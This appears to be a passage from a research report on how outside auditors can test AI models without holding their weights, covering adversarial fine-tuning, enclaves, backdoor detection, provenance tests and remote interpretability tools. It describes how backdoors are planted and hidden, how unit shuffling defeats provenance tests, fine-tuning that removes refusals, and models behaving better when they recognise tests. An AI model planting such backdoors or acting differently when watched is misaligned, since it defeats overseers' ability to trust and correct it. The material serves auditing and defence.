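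These changes probably improved the test. But the model card doesn't mention any outsider who fine-tuned the model or received its weights. The reviewers could point out weaknesses in OpenAI's attack, and SecureBio could test the result, but none of them could try a better one themselves.

### Later releases

Casper and colleagues could name only gpt-oss, but at least one other developer has since reported a similar test. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released the weights of its model Inkling in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) lists among the pre-release tests a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities.

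Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes versions of Inkling with suppressed refusals, which testers used to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. OpenAI had gone further by training gpt-oss to be better at dangerous tasks. Thinking Machines Lab reports no such training and no attacker's budget. It gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, but did the fine-tuning study itself.

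Government testers have also examined an open-weight model shortly before its release. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint evaluation by the British and American government AI testing institutes. The British institute, AISI, planned to run its own standard hacking tests on the model once the weights were public. At that point testers can fine-tune a model however they like, but attackers can too, and a bad result comes too late to stop the release.

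### What a million dollars buys

Suppose an auditor has $1 million and can rent GPUs at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour each. At $3, the money would buy a sixth fewer GPU-hours.

$1,000,000 ÷ $2.50 = 400,000 GPU-hours

With 512 GPUs, the auditor would use up this budget in about 33 days. Training gpt-oss-120b took OpenAI 2.1 million H100 hours, so the auditor could use about a fifth as much computing.

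At the same assumed price, the original training run would have cost $5.25 million, also a seven-figure sum. An attacker at the upper end of OpenAI's range could therefore rent enough computing power to repeat the whole run. This attacker mostly lacks the expertise, and the money for all the failed experiments that come before a successful run.

Outside auditors have worked on a much smaller scale. The table shows how long different numbers of GPUs would take to deliver 400,000 GPU-hours.

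| Number of GPUs | Time needed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 years | The double-blind test of Gemini used one H100 |
| 8 | 5.7 years | Verma and Drean fine-tuned a model in an enclave on eight B300s |
| 512 | 33 days | |
| 595 | 28 days | Charnock and colleagues' minimum of 20 business days is about this long |
| 2,083 | 8 days | SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight days |

Adding GPUs speeds up fine-tuning only up to a point. In reinforcement learning, each round of attempts should come from the latest version of the model, so one round has to finish before the next can make full use of it. People also need time to review the results and fix problems. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can spend a year on this, while an auditor has to finish before the release date.

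A single chip also has too little memory. An 80 GB chip can run gpt-oss-120b, but training all of its weights takes much more memory because the computer must also store gradients and running averages. A common method needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 1.9 TB for 117 billion weights, which would require 24 such chips.

Newer models are far bigger. Inkling has 975 billion weights, and Thinking Machines Lab recommends eight B300s or sixteen H200s just to run it at full precision. By the same rule of 16 bytes per weight, training it would take about 15.6 TB of memory, or roughly seven machines with eight B300s each. LoRA needs much less memory because it trains only a small set of added weights, but a rich attacker could afford to train the whole model.

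### What the host would have to provide

Ordinary fine-tuning services train a model to imitate examples that the customer sends. An auditor who wants to copy OpenAI's method needs reinforcement learning with a custom grader. In its simplest form, one step of this changes the weights θ as follows:

θ ← θ + η·(*r* − *b*)·∂log *p*(*y*)/∂θ

Here *y* is one of the model's attempts, *p*(*y*) is the probability the model gave it, *r* is the grader's score, *b* is the average score on that task, and η is again the step size. Attempts that score above the average become more likely, and the rest less likely.

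The auditor only has to supply the tasks and the score *r*. The host can calculate everything that involves θ, so the auditor doesn't need to see the weights or gradients. This also works for other training objectives, as long as the host accepts the auditor's code.

Training a model to use tools is harder to do on a sealed machine. OpenAI's biology version learned to use a web browser, but if the machine could reach the internet, malicious training code could hide pieces of the weights in search queries, and a month of training might involve millions of queries. The host could avoid this by storing copies of many web pages inside the machine. The practice networks for hacking would have to be inside it too.

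The host would also have to turn off its filters. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning with auditing agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an AI agent that inspects customers' training data and detects harmful fine-tuning before anyone deploys the model. This is useful against attackers, who may disguise harmful data as innocent. But an auditor imitating an attacker will use the same kind of data, and a good detector should flag it.

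Auditors may not be able to show their data to the host. A government institute, for example, might want to train on classified material about weapons. An enclave could hide the data during training, but the fine-tuned model will have learned some of it, and anyone who can query the model or study its weights may be able to extract it. Because the fine-tuned weights contain secrets from both sides, neither the developer nor the auditor should receive them.

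### How much of this exists already?

Thinking Machines Lab sells a training service called Tinker that offers much of the flexibility an auditor would want. Customers bring their own data, training objectives and training loops (the code that decides what happens at each step), while the company keeps the weights on its own computers. The company describes such services as a stage between letting people query a model and publishing its weights, and suggests giving vetted defenders fine-tuning access at this stage.

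Customers can custom-train a model through Tinker without holding the weights. But Inkling's weights are public, so this isn't evidence that a developer would offer the same service for its most valuable secret model. The company points out that a provider of such a service can monitor customers' use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. These are sensible protections against criminals, but an auditor would need an exemption from the guardrails and some way to keep the data private.

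Enclaves could provide the privacy, and Verma and Drean's experiments show that training works inside them. A cluster of 512 GPUs would have 64 machines with eight GPUs each. Every machine would have to check that the others were running the approved software, and encrypt any data it sent them.

Training across several machines could require them to exchange a lot of data. Commonly, each machine trains on different examples, and the machines combine their gradients after every step. For all 117 billion weights of gpt-oss-120b, the gradients come to about 234 GB at 16 bits each. The 21% slowdown that Verma and Drean measured on eight chips would extend the 33 days to 39. Encrypting traffic between machines could add more time, but someone would have to build such a cluster to measure how much.

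None of these obstacles means the auditor must hold the weights. As in tamper-resistance tests, the auditor needs only scores and some samples of the model's work. This is an engineering gap, but a larger one than for tamper-resistance tests, many of which fit on one machine.

### Skill, money and custody

Some difficulties would remain even with a perfect cluster, and giving auditors the weights wouldn't remove them either.

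One obstacle for outside auditors is that developers are often better at training models than anyone else. OpenAI did its fine-tuning with the same in-house system that it uses for its own reasoning models. Auditors with a copy of the weights and only public tools might train the model less effectively. If it then did poorly on a test, they wouldn't know whether it lacked the ability or their training was poor.

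Using an intermediary could work better here than a handover. The developer could install its training system inside the sealed cluster, where auditors could use it without reading its code. The auditors would still have to check that the developer hadn't weakened the system, for example by first training the model in a harmless subject where they know roughly how much improvement to expect.

It is fair to judge a model with published weights by what one of the world's best training teams can do with it. Few attackers are that skilled now, but the weights stay available for years, while public training methods improve and computing gets cheaper. The methods that only a leading developer has today are a reasonable guess at what attackers will have later.

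Separate million-dollar fine-tuning runs for biology and hacking would cost $2 million per model, which is a lot for a nonprofit but much less of a burden for a developer that has spent billions on training. If the developer pays, it could cut off the money when the results start to look bad, so it and the auditors would have to agree on a fixed amount of computing in advance. Thinking Machines Lab has promised grants for safety work and encourages researchers to study fine-tuning on Tinker. That would help with the cost, but a company that chooses which auditors to fund also has some control over who tests its models.

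Auditors could save money by starting small. They might spend $10,000, then $100,000, and pay for the full run only if the model's scores are still rising. But scores can level off because the training method has reached its limit, even though a different method would have raised them further.

Finally, a successful test creates a dangerous model. OpenAI kept its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss private. A leak of one would be much worse than an early leak of the original weights, because the thief would get a model that no longer refuses harmful requests and has had a million dollars' worth of training in causing harm.

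This is a good reason to use a sealed cluster even if the developer is willing to hand over the original model. After the test, the cluster can destroy the keys to the fine-tuned weights and keep only the results. The disadvantage is that nobody can then test the same model again. An auditor who wanted to repeat the test would have to keep the training data, which may itself be dangerous, and spend another million dollars.

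## What can be learned only by analysing the weights themselves?

Auditors can tell from the weights that someone has retrained a model, even if no test input reveals the change, and that one model descends from another. They can get most results of weight analysis through an intermediary, because the answers are short. The exception is a complete breakdown of a model into its parts, because the parts add up to the weights and anyone who received them would have the weights too.

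Someone can train a backdoor into a model so that it complies with any harmful request containing a secret password (the trigger). A tester who doesn't know the password sees only ordinary replies and activations, but an analyst can still search the weights for traces of the extra training.

### Subtracting one version from another

The simplest method is to subtract a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights. The table shows an invented layer with three inputs and three outputs, with each row of the weight matrix on its own line.

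| Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | 2.2, 0.1, 1.2 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 |
| 1, 3, 0 | 1.4, 3.2, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.4, 1.2, 2.4 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

All nine weights have changed, but every row of the difference is a multiple of (2, 1, 2). A matrix like this has rank one, which means that it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row:

Δ*W* = 0.9·*uv*ᵀ, with *u* = (⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and *v* = (⅔, ⅓, ⅔).

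For an input *x*, the fine-tuning adds 0.9(*v*·*x*)*u* to the layer's output. If *x* is (2, 1, 2), it adds (0.9, 1.8, 1.8). If *x* is (1, 0, −1), it adds nothing, because *v*·*x* is zero. A tester who tried only the second input would see no sign of the fine-tuning. The subtraction shows which inputs the fine-tuning affects (*v*) and what it adds to the output (*u*).

Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, splits the difference between two weight matrices into rank-one terms and orders them by size. LoRA fine-tuning produces only a few such terms. At rank 16, a change to a square matrix of width 8,192 takes 262,144 numbers to describe, while the full matrix contains 67 million.

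In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the largest terms to detect backdoors. They take the top 20 output directions *u* from each of two matrices per layer, which gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. They run ordinary conversations through the model and record how closely its activations line up with each direction. The monitor flags a later input if its activations fall outside the recorded range for any direction.

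The monitor raises few false alarms once it has seen enough text. If the *n*th input is of the same kind as the earlier ones, its chance of setting a new high or low in a given direction is 2/*n*. With 1,280 directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2,560/*n*, or 1% after 256,000 inputs.

The researchers tested nine types of backdoor on models with 7 to 8 billion weights. For eight of them, the monitor flagged at least 93% of replies to prompts with the trigger, with a false alarm rate below 1%. For the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the ordinary conversations. On five of the backdoored models, the researchers tried a detector that only queries the model. With a 2% false alarm rate, it caught between 0.3% and 32% of the triggered prompts, while the weight-based monitor caught at least 98.7%.

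Methods based on activations alone can also separate triggered prompts from normal ones, but they need examples of triggered prompts, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor does not have. In one of the backdoored models, a standard statistical method worked well when it learned from 313 triggered prompts but failed with 10.

Removing the same directions from a model's activations can undo some safeguards. Zhong and Raghunathan did this to a model that had unlearned dangerous biology and recovered 77% of the original model's performance on WMDP-Bio.

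### A changed direction still needs an explanation

The monitor raises an alarm when somebody uses the trigger. An auditor examining a model before release has the harder task of finding out what the trigger does before anyone uses it. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular open models and picked out the ones that scored highest and lowest in each direction. A language model then summarised, in at most ten words, what those conversations had in common.

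The analysis found training priorities that the researchers believe nobody had documented, such as emoji in Qwen 2.5 7B and prompts for the image generator Midjourney in all three models. They checked the emoji finding on 50 suitable prompts. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

But if none of the million conversations contains a backdoor's trigger, the summaries won't reveal it. The auditor will know that fine-tuning changed something in a certain direction but not what the change is for. The method also misses some training altogether. At least 1.7% of the fine-tuning data for OLMo was political, but none of the summaries of its directions mentioned politics.

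The subtraction also requires the earlier version of the model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to the final weights alone, it detected every backdoor in some models but did little better than chance in others. A developer therefore has to supply two sets of weights, and an auditor has to trust that the earlier set is clean.

### Was one model made from another?

Open-weight models often pass through many hands. Casper and colleagues point out that this gives more people a chance to insert harmful behaviour and makes it harder to work out who is responsible. If testers find a backdoor in one model, they also need to find the models that people built from it. Documentation is often no help, because more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have none.

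*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that uses the weights of two models to determine whether they were trained independently. The test relies on the order of the units in a hidden layer. Training starts from random weights and treats all units alike, so every order is equally likely. Fine-tuning keeps the order, so unit 500 in a child model still resembles unit 500 in its parent.

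The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other, then checks whether the pairs are in the same order. With five units, two unrelated models would match perfectly by chance once in 120 times. Llama-7B has about 11,000 units in each of 32 layers, and the test combines the evidence from all of them. It produces a *p*-value, the probability that unrelated models would look at least this similar by chance.

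Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the Llama-7B architecture. The *p*-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for each of the 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2's original training used. One of the largest models in the study, with 70 billion weights, was Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral. The test showed that it was related to Llama 2.

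A cheat can defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, which doesn't affect the model's output. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, which uses two matrices whose outputs the model multiplies together unit by unit. Anyone who shuffles the units has to shuffle both matrices the same way, so the test matches the two models' units separately for each matrix and checks whether the matches agree. It still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. Unlike the first test's output, its output is not a proven *p*-value, although it behaved like one on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

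Neither test is meant to catch distillation, because a distilled model that started from fresh random weights counts as independent.

### Family trees

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) reconstructs families of models by linking those whose weights are closest. For models fine-tuned with LoRA, it measures closeness by the rank of the difference between their weights. Two models that each differ from their shared parent by a matrix of rank 8 can differ from each other by a matrix of rank 16, so the lowest rank usually identifies the parent.

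One method tells a parent model from its child by measuring how many extreme values the weights contain. This number tends to rise during general training and fall during specialised fine-tuning. On 105 image models fine-tuned with LoRA at various ranks, the method got every link right. When it compared models by ordinary distance instead of rank, it got 78% right.

Real collections of models are messier. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) tested their method on three families from Hugging Face and found 79% to 85% of the links, compared with 19% to 51% for the earlier method. The largest language models in these families descended from one with about a billion weights. Comparing only 100 randomly chosen units per model was nearly as accurate as comparing all the weights.

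Much of the improvement came from rules about how people share models. In more than 99% of documented cases, the parent model was published before the child, and people rarely build on copies with rounded weights. Without the rule about rounded copies, accuracy on the Llama family fell from 80% to 37%. An auditor tracing a model's origins should therefore ask for dates and file formats as well as weights.

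Simple queries can often identify a model's parent too. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send short random prompts to a suspected child, its possible parent and several unrelated models, and count how often the suspect's next word matches each of the others'. If the suspect matches the possible parent significantly more often than it matches any unrelated model, the test classes the two as related. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, 90% to 95% of the pairs the test identified were related, and it found 80% to 90% of all related pairs. *Stemma* (2026) describes another test that only queries the suspect, though it needs the possible parent's word scores.

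Tests that use only outputs are weaker if someone has changed a model heavily or is trying to hide its origin. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's outputs were less similar to those of its descendant CodeLlama than to those of two unrelated models. Queries may be enough for a routine check, but the weights provide much stronger evidence in a legal dispute.

### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

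Parameter decomposition, a more ambitious approach, aims to split a model's weights into parts that each do one job, so that an analyst can study them separately. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues first tried it on toy networks in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025).

The version in Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces like the one in the example above:

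*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

An extra term covers anything the pieces leave out. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows, because models often store more concepts than they have units. A training process adjusts the pieces until only a few are needed for each input. To check that the rest are unnecessary, it searches for the combination of them whose removal does the most damage and penalises any resulting change in the model's output.

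Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They traced the pieces involved in closing brackets and in choosing between words such as "his" and "her". They also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and the edit had the expected effect.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies a related method to all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million weights, and produces 442,368 components. When the researchers removed one pair of components, the attention pattern they had linked to it (a pattern in how the model draws on earlier words) largely disappeared. The method did not fully separate some mechanisms from each other.

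GPT-2 small is about 8,000 times smaller than a model with a trillion weights. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) warn that decomposing large models takes vast computing power. Their method separates out only the components that handle chosen inputs and leaves everything else in one large remainder. They used it to extract the part of a small model that processes CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computing that a full decomposition had taken.

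Parameter decomposition might one day expose a backdoor as a component with a suspicious function. But these methods identify which components matter by running text through the model. If the trigger never occurs in that text, the method won't necessarily separate the backdoor from the rest of the weights.

### Backdoors that the weights don't reveal

Some backdoors are impossible to find in practice even with all the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved this for certain simple networks. Their main example is a classifier that computes

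*h*(*x*) = sign of Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*)).

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each *gᵢ* at random, leaves them fixed, and trains only the final weights *wᵢ*. A dishonest trainer picks a secret list of numbers *k* and draws each *gᵢ* so that *gᵢ*·*k* is close to a half-integer, such as −0.5 or 1.5. Adding *k* to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and flips the classifier's decision. If the classifier approves loans, the trainer could sell applicants a small change to their applications that turns a refusal into an approval.

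The *gᵢ* look like ordinary random numbers to anyone who doesn't know *k*. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an efficient method of telling the *gᵢ* from random numbers would also solve problems about lattices (high-dimensional grids of points) that cryptographers believe are intractable. This holds even if the investigator has the training data as well as the weights. However, anyone who sees an input both with and without the change can subtract one from the other to get *k*.

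The proof covers two training procedures:

- the cosine network above, with any method of training the final weights
- a network with one hidden layer of randomly chosen ReLU units, under a different assumption, the hardness of finding a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network.

It doesn't cover training all the weights by gradient descent, which is how developers train language models. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors could survive such training.

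"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor that works in any model. The trainer adds a small circuit that checks the input for a valid digital signature and takes over the output if it finds one. The backdoor provably can't be found with any feasible number of queries, but someone reading the weights might notice the circuit.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to networks with many layers. The first layer must be random, fixed and narrower than the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The trainer secretly knows a list of numbers that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output, so the model gives nearly the same output for two very different inputs. Honestly trained models of this type also have such lists, but nobody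 can find them efficiently. Honestly trained and backdoored models are therefore nearly indistinguishable, even to an investigator with unlimited computing power.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the earlier cosine construction. People without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the secret one, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage. They report that other researchers have designed undetectable backdoors for a class of language models, but these are far too inefficient to use, and even the versions without a backdoor must contain scrambled circuits.

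### Backdoors planted through training data

An attacker who can only tamper with training data has less power than a dishonest developer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who plants a backdoor by labelling some training examples as triggers and others as normal. If the model can learn to recognise the trigger from those labels, a defender can learn the same rule, given the weights, the training method and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attack also fails because the model can't learn it either.

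Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with the proof. The attack and the defender's reconstruction became more accurate together when the attacker's secret was a single position in the input, but neither did better than chance when the secret was cryptographically hard to learn.

The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which could come from an investigation after an attack. Some existing methods use gradients to search for inputs that set off a backdoor, but Kaneko finds that examples produced this way become less useful as the trigger rule gets more complex. The proof also doesn't cover a developer who writes the backdoor directly into the weights or rigs the random numbers used in training.

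Giving auditors the weights would not help them find undetectable backdoors, since the proofs of undetectability already assume that the investigator has the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead. The auditor could supply the random numbers for training and require a cryptographic proof that the developer used them and followed the agreed procedure. This would be expensive, and it only works if both sides can specify the training procedure in advance.

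### What would have to leave the sealed machine?

Whether an intermediary can run these methods depends mainly on what each one has to export.

| Analysis | Input | Output | Largest model tried | Would the full output reveal the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference (Zhong and Raghunathan) | Weights before and after fine-tuning, ordinary conversations | Directions, alarms or short descriptions | 8 billion weights | It could reveal the fine-tuning |
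| Independence test (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights of two models | One number | 70 billion weights | No |
| Family tree (Horwitz and colleagues) | Weights and upload dates of many models | A list of parents | About 1 billion weights | No |
| Full parameter decomposition (*Weights Read and Write Features*) | Weights and text | Components that add up to the weights | 124 million weights | Yes |

The independence test is the easiest case because two rival companies could settle a dispute by putting their models in a sealed machine that outputs only a *p*-value.

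Weight differences require more care. If the auditor exports *u*, *v* and the size of each of the top 20 terms for a matrix, and the developer used LoRA with a rank of 20 or less, those terms are the complete change to that matrix. Anyone with the original model could then rebuild the fine-tuned one. Exporting only the *u* directions avoids this, and they take up about 10 MB for a model with 32 layers of width 4,096. Exporting only the descriptions would be safer still, at about 80 KB for 1,280 of them, but the machine would need a language model to write them.

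A full decomposition of the weights makes unrestricted access necessary only if the auditor has to export all of it, and a safety audit rarely needs every component. An auditor investigating one behaviour could search on the machine that holds the weights and export only the few relevant components. A rank-one component of a matrix of width 8,192 takes up 33 kilobytes at 16 bits per number.

Nobody can make sense of 67 million numbers by looking at them, so researchers work from charts and statistics. An intermediary can release those, so wanting to read the raw weights would be a poor reason to hand them over.

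### Developing methods on open models

Inventing a new analysis involves trial and error. Horwitz and colleagues, for example, tried four statistics for telling parent models from child models, and only one gave consistent results. They didn't need a closed model for this, since thousands of open ones were available. An auditor could also develop an analysis on open models, then submit the finished code to run on a closed one.

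This should work well for Zhu and colleagues' first test, because its *p*-value is valid for any model whose training meets the stated assumptions. Other methods may fail on a new model without any obvious sign, so if the code detects no backdoor, the auditor can't tell whether the model is clean or the method failed.

As a control experiment, the auditor could plant a known backdoor in a temporary copy of the closed model inside the sealed machine and check whether the code finds it. If it doesn't, the machine could release histograms of the weights to help the auditor work out what went wrong. A histogram of one matrix's weights with 1,000 bars takes up about 4 kilobytes, so the machine could release many of them. Success would show only that the method can find backdoors similar to the planted one.

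Open models are a poor substitute if the closed model has a new architecture. The developer could train a small model with the same architecture and give that to auditors, which would reveal the design but not the valuable weights. Auditors would still have to examine the large model's internals to study features that appear only in very large models.

Researchers can already download open models with hundreds of billions of weights, but they still haven't found an affordable way to decompose one, so access isn't yet the main obstacle to parameter decomposition.

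## Can exploratory interpretability research be done through an interface?

Outside researchers already explore the internals of very large models through remote platforms, without holding the weights. These models' weights are public, so the platforms don't have to prevent theft. With a closed model, the main obstacle would be the time it takes to approve each step, though better software could remove most of that delay. But a researcher who wants to download a model's activations in bulk is asking for something close to the weights.

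### When nobody can plan the analysis

An auditor who runs a benchmark writes the code once, and the developer reviews it once. In exploratory interpretability, researchers choose each analysis based on the previous result. They may find within an hour of the developer approving their code that they need different code, which the developer would also have to review.

PySyft, the software behind the enclave tests of GPT-2 and Gemini, treats each analysis as a separate request. According to OpenMined's *Jobs API (.jobs)*, each piece of code a researcher sends becomes a job on the data owner's server, and the researcher can keep working until the result arrives. This helps only if the researcher has something else to do in the meantime.

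Preparing and approving an experiment can take much longer than running it. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) ran a standard interpretability experiment on 32 examples with Llama 3.1 8B in about a third of a second. In OpenMined's 2024 pilot, people took about 27 minutes to prepare and approve a single computation. At those speeds, an investigation with 200 steps would need just over a minute of computing and 90 hours of preparation and approval. If a security team spent a working day on each request, the 200 steps would take more than nine months. Later requests would probably go faster than the first, but SecureBio had only eight days with GPT-5.5.

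The researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed in 2023 disagreed about whether an interface could ever be enough. One thought interpretability needed "full code access to the model in some complicated way", at least for now. Another thought researchers could map which parts of a model matter for an answer without seeing the numbers inside the model.

### An investigation, step by step

Suppose an auditor suspects that a closed model behaves better when it recognises a test. The model has 80 layers and a residual stream of width 8,192.

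The auditor writes a few thousand prompts, half of which look like tests, and trains a probe on the activations at each layer to tell the two halves apart. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can train a probe without seeing the activations, so the interface only has to return the probe's accuracy.

To find a feature, the auditor runs the best probe on ordinary text and reads the passages that score highest. Many of them contain invented company names, so the probe may have learned to detect fake names instead of tests. The auditor writes new prompts that separate the two, subtracts the average activations on prompts that don't seem like tests from the average on prompts that do, and gets a cleaner direction *v*. Nobody could have planned this step in advance, because it depends on what the passages contain.

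The auditor **steers** the model by subtracting a multiple of *v* from the residual stream while the model answers. If the model then breaks more rules, its recognition of tests was probably affecting its behaviour. Steering requires permission to change activations.

**Trace the causes.** Next, the auditor wants to know which words and layers produce the recognition. In activation patching, the machine runs the model on a test-like prompt but replaces the activations at one place with those from an ordinary prompt. If the score for *v* falls, that place matters. With 80 layers and a prompt of 200 tokens, there are 16,000 places to try. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all of the effects at once:

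change in *m* ≈ (*a*′ − *a*)·∂*m*/∂*a*

Here *m* is the score, *a* is the activation at one place on the test-like prompt, and *a*′ is the activation at the same place on the ordinary prompt. The machine needs two runs and one gradient calculation instead of 16,000 runs. Exporting the gradients would take 262 MB and could help a thief reconstruct the weights, while the 16,000 estimates take up 32 KB.

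**Train a new tool.** The direction *v* may still mix several concepts, so the auditor trains a sparse autoencoder. Tlaie and Farrell describe this as probably one of the most promising interpretability techniques, and researchers have applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It approximates each activation *x* as a sum of directions *dᵢ*, most of which are switched off for any given input:

*x* ≈ Σ *fᵢ*(*x*)*dᵢ*

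Training minimises the error in this sum plus a penalty on the total size of the *fᵢ*, which keeps most of them at zero. This requires many activations, and storing those from a single layer for a billion tokens would take 16 TB, about 80 times the size of a model with 100 billion weights.

As a final check, the auditor edits the weights to stop a layer from writing *v* into the residual stream. The edit replaces the layer's output matrix *W* with *W* − *vv*ᵀ*W*, where *v* has length 1. The machine has to make this change on a temporary copy of the model.

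The table compares what the machine has to provide with what the auditor has to see. The sizes are rough estimates.

| Step | What the machine provides | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe | Activations for a few thousand prompts | Accuracy at each layer (under 1 KB) |
| Find a feature | Activations for a large body of text | The highest-scoring passages (100 KB) |
| Steer | Changes to activations | A thousand replies (2 MB) |
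| Trace the causes | Activations and gradients | A map of 16,000 scores (32 KB) |
| Train a new tool | Bulk activations (16 TB) | Passages that switch on a few hundred features (1 MB) |
| Edit the weights | Changes to a temporary copy | A thousand replies (2 MB) |

The auditor sees about 5 MB in total, although the machine handles terabytes. Tlaie and Farrell likewise class most of these techniques as grey-box, though their chart places the study of whole circuits (groups of components that work together) at the white-box end.

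### Platforms that run researchers' experiments

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), run from Northeastern University, already offers most of these operations on open-weight models. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes a free service for researchers and teachers who have an American affiliation or collaborator. Users write their experiments with NNsight, an open-source extension of PyTorch.

A researcher using NNsight writes ordinary Python code that refers to a model's internals as if the model were on the same computer. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe a design in which NNsight turns this code into an intervention graph, a list of operations and the places where they connect to the model, instead of running the code immediately. NNsight then sends the graph to the NDIF server, which carries out the operations while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher has marked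 to save.

In one example, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three of the model's internal units to 10. The model then produces a word like "lie" instead of "truth". The experiment takes three lines of code, and the weights never leave the server.

NNsight can also calculate gradients, update weights and run training loops. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that it can express any experiment that researchers could write with PyTorch's standard tools for intercepting a model's computation. The November 2026 release, described in *nnsight*, runs the same code on a laptop or on NDIF, so researchers can debug an experiment on a small model and then run it on a large one.

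NDIF's restrictions mainly stop researchers from interfering with each other. Many people share one running model, so each experiment works on a copy of the parameters and leaves the original unchanged. Remote code can use only Python modules on an approved list. These rules are not designed to keep the weights secret. A closed model would also need limits on what researchers save, because saved activations can reveal the weights.

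Anthropic built an internal system called Garçon that lets its researchers run any code on large models hosted on a remote cluster. One person's code could disrupt another's work, so each user needs a separate copy of the model, which is expensive. Garçon shows that researchers can explore a closed model remotely, but its users are employees whom the company already trusts.

vLLM-Lens, the tool that Pour Demain ran in an enclave, gives researchers less freedom. They attach settings to a prompt, such as which layers to copy and which direction to add. Anyone who wants a different kind of operation has to edit the tool's source code, according to *vLLM-Lens*.

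| System | What researchers send | What they can do | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garçon | Any code | Anything the code can do to the model | Anthropic's staff only |
| NNsight on NDIF | A list of operations | Read and change activations, take gradients, train tools, change a copy of the weights | Open-weight models only |
| vLLM-Lens | Settings attached to a prompt | Read the residual stream and add to it | New operations need changes to the tool |

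vLLM-Lens is fast and works on very large models. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, in under four and a half minutes on 16 H100 chips. In a test with a smaller model on one chip, it was 8 to 45 times faster than the alternatives. But the developers had tuned the tool on the same cluster, and they expect a newer version of NNsight to close most of the gap.

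*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to capture and steer activations in models with up to 70 billion weights without slowing them down. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) can also read a model's attention, which shows which earlier words the model is drawing on. One use is detecting instructions hidden in a document.

Speed and size matter because some behaviour appears only in large models. *vLLM-Lens* cites research that found awareness of being tested in Kimi K2.5 but not in smaller models. An auditor who worked only with small open models could not have studied this behaviour.

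Researchers who have a model's weights may still be unable to study it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Much better open models were available, but many researchers lacked the hardware or engineering skill to work on them. A good remote platform may be more useful to these researchers than weights they can't run.

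Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues believe that companies could offer the same kind of access to closed models while protecting the weights. NDIF itself hosts none.

### The auditing game

The best-known evidence that deeper access helps comes from a game Anthropic organised in 2025, in which teams tried to find a language model's hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, and a team limited to an interface did not.

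The team with the interface lacked the training data as well as the weights, so the comparison doesn't show that auditors need the weights. The missing data could explain the whole difference. If the data contained documents about the objective, a team could have found them with a text search, without looking inside the model.

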